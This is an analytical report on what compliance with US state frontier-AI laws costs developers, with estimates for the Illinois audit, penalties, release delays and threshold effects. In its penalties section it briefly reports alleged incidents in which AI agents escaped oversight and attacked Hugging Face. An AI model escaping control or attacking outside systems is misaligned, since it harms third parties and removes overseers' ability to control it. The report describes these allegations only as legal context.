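Many law firms, consultancies and audit firms, which see compliance work directly, have published guidance on the frontier laws. The guidance lists tasks in detail but almost never estimates their cost. No survey or interview study of developers' compliance staff appears to provide these estimates either. The largest unpriced item is the annual independent audit that Illinois requires from 2028, and its fee has to be estimated from the fees for other kinds of audit.

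### Tasks without prices

After California enacted SB 53, the law firm Steptoe called the implications for developers "substantial". It advised them to write a framework and a procedure for revising it, check that whistleblowers can report anonymously, build a system to detect and report incidents, and keep detailed records of their tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gave similar advice for New York and also recommended that companies check how much of their existing documentation they could reuse. Neither firm estimated how many people or months the work would take.

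Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) contains the closest thing to a cost statement. The firm told developers that already comply with California and New York law to expect only "modest adjustments" for the duties Illinois shares with those states, and no significant new spending for more than a year. This is compatible with Steptoe's assessment, because Steptoe was addressing companies that faced their first frontier law, while Latham was addressing companies that faced their third.

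Latham's assessment deserves some weight because law firms sell compliance advice and have little reason to tell clients they need less of it. It is consistent with the rough estimate of 180 staff hours for Illinois's requirements other than the audit. It also contradicts NetChoice's prediction of a compliance nightmare, at least for duties the states copied from one another.

Deloitte's *Turn AI compliance automation into downstream value* warrants more skepticism. Deloitte argues that fines of up to $30 million per violation justify early spending on automated compliance, a service it promotes in the same article. But New York has since cut its maximum fine to $3 million, and to $1 million for a first violation. If automation removed a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine, it would have been worth $1.5 million under the old limit and would be worth $150,000 under the new one.

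Deloitte also recommends continuous monitoring because, it says, the California and New York laws cover warning signs such as the theft of model weights, even when nobody is hurt. But neither state requires developers to report a theft that injures nobody, so the reporting rules add little to the other good reasons a developer may have for continuous monitoring.

Lawyers have also made mistakes by relying on outdated bill texts. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still described New York's law as having a $100 million test for computing costs and a threshold of 100 victims, although the amended law contains neither.

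Developers' staff have said little in public about the hours or budgets that compliance takes. In its statement on complying with SB 53, Anthropic argues for flexible, "lightweight" transparency standards that apply only to established frontier developers. This suggests the company worries about the burden on others, but the statement does not measure the burden on Anthropic.

The practitioners' accounts are hard to compare with government figures because they cover different things. California's $2.7 million a year is what state agencies will spend. The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours covered only the time spent on quarterly reports. A law firm's checklist covers everything a company has to build, including work it may have finished years ago. Trade associations often warned about liability or audits in bills that legislators later changed. The accounts agree most on who does the work.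 The tasks on the law firms' checklists would occupy many of the same teams that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed.

### What the Illinois auditor must examine

Practitioners disagree about the audit's scope. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and KPMG describe an audit of the framework requirements. Levi and colleagues, Latham and Cooley (2026) describe an audit of the whole act. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. A developer that asked for an audit of the whole act would also pay for a review of its incident reports, whistleblower process and ownership statement.

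Section 10 requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it. The auditor therefore has to compare the framework with the law's ten topics and then check whether the company kept its commitments. The second task is likely to take longer, and it grows with the number of commitments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an auditor spent ten hours on each commitment that Zhu traced. At the $290 an hour that California's economists assumed for top security auditors, the checks would cost about $200,000 for Anthropic's 69 commitments and $96,000 for Google DeepMind's 33. Companies therefore have an incentive to make fewer commitments, because doing so lowers their audit bill.

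The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. DLA Piper points out that the act does not define internal controls. Latham & Watkins suggests that they could include a chief AI safety officer, oversight by a board committee, written procedures for escalating incidents and periodic internal reviews. A developer without such arrangements would have to create them before the first audit. Cooley, which advertises its experience with new kinds of audit, warns that they can take a long time to design and launch.

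Illinois requires the auditor to check whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework would control the risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the first check a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore pass if its framework covered the ten topics and it did what the framework described.

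Homewood and colleagues also outline three levels of effort for a voluntary compliance review. The table sets them beside the Illinois requirements.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and subject experts | Independent third party with access to frontier-safety expertise |
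| Evidence | Public documents and organization charts | Also internal procedures and interviews | Also operational and technical records | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Publication | Only the fact that a review took place | Overall result | Summary report | Summary and redacted full report |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | Every year |

Illinois goes beyond the minimalist review in every row, and it makes more public than the comprehensive one. Cost estimates could differ most on the evidence row, because one auditor may accept interviews and meeting records while another may want logs from the systems that trained and tested the models.

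*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes still broader audits that would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate both their systems and their practices, using deep access to non-public information. It describes standards for working with outside assessors as nascent. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no established standard exists for auditing a frontier AI framework, so the first few audits will help set one.

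### When the first audit falls due and who can perform it

A large developer must begin retaining an auditor on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and need an auditor by April 1. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

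Companies will probably spend money on preparation before the legal requirement to be audited begins. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before then. A company that followed this advice might pay for two audits by the end of 2028, although the trial should make the second one quicker.

Latham expects the act to significantly reduce the number of qualified auditors in the short term, because it requires auditors to have safety expertise and be financially independent, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Financial auditors may know little about AI safety, and safety researchers may never have performed a formal audit.

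Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, AI evaluators such as METR, security auditors, consultancies and law firms as possible reviewers, and suggest combining two kinds of reviewer. Deloitte and KPMG, both on the list, could profit from the rules they advise on. Some of the paper's authors work for METR or SaferAI, which could also gain from a market in safety reviews. A joint team would have the necessary expertise, but the developer would have to vet and pay two firms.

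The ban on financial interests may cause disputes because the act does not define the term. The ban clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it rules out a consultancy that resells the developer's models to its own clients.

Developers helped shape these terms. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, says later amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of proprietary information. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that senators filed all four floor amendments between May 11 and May 21, 2026, and passed the bill on May 21, which left little time to work out a price for the audit.

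Other states may narrow the choice of auditors further. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has created a registry of AI auditors and will prohibit unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The coalition campaigns for such rules and helped lawmakers with them. Registration could help developers find a competent auditor, but an audit under Illinois law carried out at a developer's San Francisco office might require a firm that satisfies both states.

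### What an audit might cost

No developer or auditor appears to have published a fee for an audit like the one in Illinois. The best available evidence comes from partly similar work.

| Comparison | Price | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California security audit, company with revenue above $1 billion | $362,500 (official forecast) | Outsiders check a company's controls | Established standards and many auditors |
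| External evaluation of one 10^26 model | About €216,000 (The Future Society's assumption) | Same technical experts | Tests a model, not a company's compliance |
| Sarbanes-Oxley audit of financial controls, first year | About $1.3 million (average in a 2005 survey) | Yearly report on internal controls under a new law | Covers finances across a whole company |
| EU audit of a very large online platform | Fee not normally published | Yearly audit of how a technology company manages risk | Covers many more duties |

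The security audit is the best guide to the procedure for an AI audit. In both, an auditor takes a list of controls, asks for evidence that each one works and reports the gaps. California's forecast probably understates the Illinois audit fee, because AI auditors have no established checklist and will face little competition.

The Future Society's figure is a better guide to the price of expertise than to how long the work takes. It assumed that evaluators charge $3,000 a day. At that rate, four auditors working 30 days each on an Illinois audit would charge $360,000, almost the same as California's forecast for a security audit. Eight auditors working 60 days each would charge $1.44 million. The team sizes are guesses, but the smaller team roughly corresponds to an audit that relies on documents and interviews, and the larger team to one that also examines technical records.

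The higher figure is close to the average Sarbanes-Oxley fee, which would be more than $2 million at today's prices. A Sarbanes-Oxley audit covered every part of a company that handled money, whereas a framework involves fewer teams. But Illinois auditors might try to protect their reputations by testing more than officials expect, as the first Sarbanes-Oxley auditors did.

The closest legal parallel to the Illinois audit requirement is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Cooley sees both laws as part of a move from self-reporting to outside verification. Platforms must publish the European audit reports but not the fees. Even if the fees were known, they would probably overstate the cost of an Illinois audit, because the European auditors also examine content moderation, advertising and recommendation systems.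 European rules also specify how certain auditors must be of their conclusions, while Illinois's do not.

A fee between $350,000 and $1.5 million therefore seems plausible for a large developer. The developer's own staff time would cost less, roughly $35,000 to $175,000 for 350 hours. A $1.5 million fee would be 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a negligible share for Google or Microsoft. Homewood and colleagues warn that some review costs are the same whatever the scope, so they would burden smaller AI companies most.

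Several of the developer's choices could move the fee within this range. Reviewers usually charge by time, so an audit costs more when the evidence is scattered across many teams. Homewood and colleagues recommend appointing one employee to coordinate requests and involving lawyers early. The act also lets a developer restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises, which protects secrets but slows the work.

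The case for some protection is strong. Homewood and colleagues describe a worker at Amazon Web Services who found a flaw during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

The added cost also depends on which outside reviews a developer already buys. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had promised third-party reviews of its compliance about once a year, limited to procedure. For Anthropic, much of the Illinois audit may replace work it would have commissioned anyway. The added cost would then come from the detailed assessment of controls, the stricter independence rules and the preparation of a report for publication. OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had made no firm commitment to external audits, so nearly the whole fee would probably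 be a new cost for them.

Publishing a report creates additional legal work. Cooley warns that the report could show regulators a company's weaknesses and become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers will want to read the drafts and decide what to redact. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives the state a right to the full report, so redactions offer some protection. But the attorney general will see every deviation that remains in the redacted copy, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

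### Whether one audit could serve several laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit in nearly the same words as Illinois law. It copies the conditions on competence, independence and payment, and would require the same items in the report. The federal auditor would check only whether the company followed its framework, while the Illinois auditor also reviews transparency reports and internal-risk summaries. The federal bill would explicitly give auditors access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

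One audit firm could meet both sets of conditions in a single visit if it followed the broader requirement on each point. Two reports would then cost little more than one. This would work even if the federal audit did not qualify as a substitute under Illinois's conditions.

The federal audit requirement would also cover some companies that the Illinois requirement does not. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A well-funded newcomer with few customers could therefore need a federal audit without having an Illinois audit to reuse.

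The bill adds a much more demanding review for the biggest developers. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization. That organization would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not do. It would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the organization would then have seven days to give an opinion on them. The developer would send the government a further report within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

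In a normal year, this process would produce at least two assessments, two responses, two opinions and two follow-up reports, on top of the annual audit. The government could order extra assessments after an incident. If each scheduled assessment cost as much as an Illinois audit, the developer's yearly fees would triple. They might rise further, because judging adequacy takes more technical work than checking compliance. Licensing could also exclude firms close to the AI industry, which are the most likely to have the right experts.

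The earlier Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft contains a similar scheme. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee the organizations. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department and calls for annual Government Accountability Office reports on the verification market, including its capacity and any barriers to entry. Those reports could provide the first official evidence on whether auditors are scarce.

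The Illinois audit would help less in Europe, because the EU's Code of Practice asks outside evaluators to test some models, and the Illinois auditor only checks compliance records. The audit could still give a developer evidence for the yearly review of its European framework. If a developer uses one framework on both continents, the Illinois auditor will have to decide whether the audit covers promises written only for the EU, such as those on harmful manipulation.

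### Hiring and securities filings

Job advertisements and team sizes would be a good check on the hour estimates, but there appears to be no public count of the staff who work on these laws. If a developer employed ten people solely to comply with one state's law, even Rinehart's highest estimate, equivalent to about 1.4 employees, would be far too low. A single advertisement is much weaker evidence, since a compliance lawyer at an AI company may also handle privacy, export controls and European law.

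Securities filings are an equally weak source, even though companies can be sued for misleading statements in them. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing devotes 93 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes risks ranging from the company's dispute with the Pentagon to human extinction. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list doesn't show how much they spend on compliance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses most of what such filings contain as boilerplate.

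US securities rules require a company to describe the effects of complying with government regulation only when those effects are material, meaning important to investors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A compliance bill of $2 million a year would be 0.0015 percent of the cash on hand, and one of $50 million would be 0.04 percent. Anthropic could reasonably leave out either figure, so readers could not tell from a filing without a number which was closer to the actual cost. Google, Microsoft and Meta report for whole corporate groups, where these costs would be even harder to see.

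A stock market listing would slightly change Anthropic's compliance costs. As a public company, it would have fewer owners to name in its New York and Illinois ownership statements. It would also have to follow the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial controls, and the staff and software it needs for those could help it prepare for the Illinois audit. It would then be hard to tell which law had caused the expense.

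## Costs that hours and fees leave out

Estimates of staff time, state assessments and audit fees omit several costs. A developer may pay a penalty for breaking a published promise, release a model late, reveal useful information to a rival, or divert executives to deal with an incident. Nobody appears to have measured these costs for a frontier disclosure law, but the first disputes in California give some evidence about them.

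### Penalties and misleading statements

A company that tries to comply can still make a mistake or disagree with officials about what its own framework requires. The expected cost of the resulting fines and legal fees is part of the cost of complying, even though fines are penalties for not complying. If a careful developer had a 2 percent chance each year of paying a $1 million fine and $3 million in legal fees, its expected cost would be $80,000 a year.

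| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct that can lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same, plus failing to obtain an audit |
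| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models |

For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest state fine for a single violation. Only a state's attorney general can seek that state's fines, though California also lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

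The California and New York statutes do not explain how to count violations. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI in September 2026 of at least three breaches of SB 53. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. If a court disagreed, the maximum fine would be $3 million if it counted one violation per model, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

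SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. New York has the same exception, and Illinois has a good-faith exception too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But in California and New York, the exception covers only statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework might have a defense for what it said about its compliance, but not for failing to do what it had promised. A court could still consider the severity of the violation when setting the fine.

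Misleading the public about safety was already risky before these laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The unfair-competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the California Department of Justice, so 400 violations could cost $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

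Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they disregarded safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Florida is not one of the three states with frontier disclosure laws, so developers would have most of their exposure to this kind of lawsuit even without those laws. The laws add to that exposure by requiring more statements that could turn out to be false and by setting specific fines for broken commitments.

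### Whether companies promise less

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through", as the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. If OpenAI had never promised to publish risk tiers, it could not have broken that promise. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend fewer or vaguer commitments.

xAI's replacement of a numerical limit on dishonest answers with a general statement in June 2026 fits this explanation. But the company may also have decided that the test no longer measured anything useful, or wanted more freedom to compete. Zhu's figures show no rise in the share of weakening changes after SB 53 took effect, but the comparison is imperfect. Zhu divided the revisions at the start of 2026, so the versions that Anthropic and xAI published in late December, with the law about to take effect, count as earlier ones.

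By contrast, OpenAI promised more about loss of control in its legally binding document. It kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside the framework it wrote for regulators, and the Midas Project says that only the newer one covers that risk. European law is a likely reason, because the newer framework's four risk categories match the risks that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess.

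Researchers could run a better test on OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their binding and voluntary promises in separate documents, by comparing how often the companies weaken each kind in the same months. If they weaken both equally often, competition or changing technology is a more likely cause than fear of fines. If binding promises do become weaker, the developer's costs fall, but the public gets less information and perhaps less safety.

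### Delay to a model's release

Paperwork delays a release only if it takes longer than the rest of the launch preparation. The transparency reports for California and New York are unlikely to do so, because neither state has to approve them first. A missing ownership statement or an unpaid assessment could delay a launch in New York, but the EU's report is more likely to cause a delay because it is due before release. According to Latham & Watkins, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary federal review of new models, but any delay from that review is not a cost of the disclosure laws.

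Delaying a model's release even briefly could cost a company more than all the staff time spent on a state's filings. If a new model raised revenue by 10 percent at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, each day of delay would postpone about $13.7 million in sales. At a company with $500 million in annual revenue, each day would postpone about $137,000. The lost profit would be smaller, since some customers would buy later and the company wouldn't have to pay to serve them in the meantime.

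No developer appears to have blamed SB 53 for a late release. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the law evidently permits a fast schedule. But the Midas Project says OpenAI skipped work that its framework required. If that is right, a fully compliant developer might have been slower.

The framework itself could cause a longer delay. A company might have promised to hold back a dangerous model until certain safeguards work when a rival releases a similar one. SB 53 requires the company to keep its promise or publicly justify changing it, whereas without the law it could quietly drop the promise. Waiting might be very expensive, but the law is meant to make companies keep such promises.

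### Trade secrets and security

A published framework or test result might help a competitor copy a technique or an attacker find a weakness. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if released. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) advises legal teams to decide which parts of internal protocols and test results they can withhold, and warns that excessive redaction may defeat the purpose of the disclosure.

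California and New York both exempt incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use from public-records requests, but officials can share some of them with other agencies. California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing an incident report. New York's office may consider these but doesn't have to, and it can also share the internal-risk summaries. Each additional recipient is another place a document could leak from, so the risk of a leak rises with the number of states, even when they all require the same document.

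The strongest public objection to disclosure on trade-secret grounds concerns California's training-data law. xAI sued to block that law on December 29, 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The frontier laws do not require developers to reveal their training data. xAI published its revised safety framework the next day, which suggests that it found safety disclosure less threatening, though it may just have preferred to challenge one law at a time.

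### Executives' time

A serious incident takes up the time of people whose work others can't easily do. If ten executives and senior researchers each spent 20 hours on an incident during New York's 72-hour reporting period, their time would cost $200,000 at a hypothetical $1,000 an hour, and the delay to their other work could cost more.

A company would spend most of that time even without a disclosure law, because it would still have to stop the attack and deal with the victims. The law adds the time it takes to decide whether the event is reportable and to approve a short statement.

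Investigations also involve senior staff. Altman and other OpenAI leaders met Bonta in 2025 to discuss children's safety (Insurance Journal, 2025). In September 2026 Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of the Hugging Face investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Answering a subpoena can occupy lawyers and engineers for months, but this burden comes from being investigated, and a company that files its reports on time may never face it.

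### Firms near the thresholds

A developer's duties increase in two steps.

| Developer | Main duties under the state laws | Fines under those laws |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | None | None |
| Model above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None |
| Model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million | Also a framework, risk summaries, ownership statements, fees and the Illinois audit | Up to the maximums given above |

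The requirements in the middle row are less demanding than they look, because the fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to publish a transparency report would break SB 53 without risking the $1 million fine. Bonta might still be able to sue it under the unfair-competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice.

A fixed compliance cost of $1 million is 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue but 0.002 percent of $50 billion, so relative to revenue it is a hundred times larger for the smaller company. The full cost applies as soon as a company crosses the revenue threshold, so one whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales and takes on $1 million in costs. Holding revenue down to avoid the cost would make little financial sense, because a company growing by 20 percent a year would give up about $100 million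 in sales to save $1 million. Splitting the company in two would not avoid the cost either, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

The computing threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut the total by a tenth and have no duties under the state laws. It would have to keep later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under the threshold too, because all three states count them toward the total. The tactic is useless to a company whose rivals train models several times larger.

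The developers closest to this threshold are those whose largest models are among the roughly fifteen that Epoch placed between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Some belong to corporate groups with revenue far above $500 million, so they would take on the full set of duties as soon as they crossed the threshold. No public list appears to identify a frontier developer with revenue just under $500 million.

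Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just below one threshold or the other, but it names no company that has done so. Avoidance would be hard to prove because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power most models used, and a company may train a smaller model because it is cheaper.

Some companies will pay for compliance before they reach either threshold. Latham & Watkins advises developers approaching frontier scale to build their compliance systems well in advance. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors fear customers and investors will expect exempt startups to follow the same practices as covered developers. Early spending makes the rise in costs at the threshold less sudden, but it also extends those costs to companies that legislators meant to spare.

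### Possible savings

Disclosure might also save developers money. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that better documentation of risk management can make frontier AI safer and cheaper to develop. It starts from American negligence law, under which courts can fault a company for skipping a reasonable precaution even if few companies take it. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, although many tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer with good records can show that it took reasonable precautions.

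To support this, Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power, based partly on discussions with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that good governance records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. They also argue that strict documentation in aviation was expensive at first but made legal risks more predictable.

Kierans and colleagues give no cost figures, and their comparison with nuclear power has a serious weakness. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators. Kierans and colleagues recommend a similar cap for AI developers that obtain a safety certificate, but Gluck finds no safe harbor in either California's or New York's law, so a developer that complies with both can still lose a lawsuit over harm its model causes.

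Records can also help the other side. Kierans and colleagues say that a public commitment to a safety standard strengthens the case against a company that ignores it, and California is now using OpenAI's assurances in this way. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of facing a $500 million claim. Records that reduce its chance of losing from 50 to 40 percent would save it $500,000 a year on average, while records that expose a lapse and raise that chance to 60 percent would cost it the same amount.

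A company can use its records in court without publishing them. Most of the benefit that *Catastrophic Liability* describes comes from keeping good records, which careful developers presumably did before SB 53. The argument is strongest for a developer that takes sensible precautions but documents them badly, since a legal duty might push it into profitable record-keeping that it had neglected. Even then, the savings would come later than the costs. Kierans and colleagues concede that documentation may slow development at first and that some firms may gain from secrecy in the short term.

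Common reporting formats could save developers time on customer questionnaires. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. If a standard system card saved a developer two hours on each of 500 customer questionnaires a year, it would save 1,000 hours, more than the 638 hours that New York and Illinois together add in the rough estimate based on staff time. But developers published system cards before the laws required them, and the states prescribe topics without a common layout, so customers may keep sending their own questionnaires.
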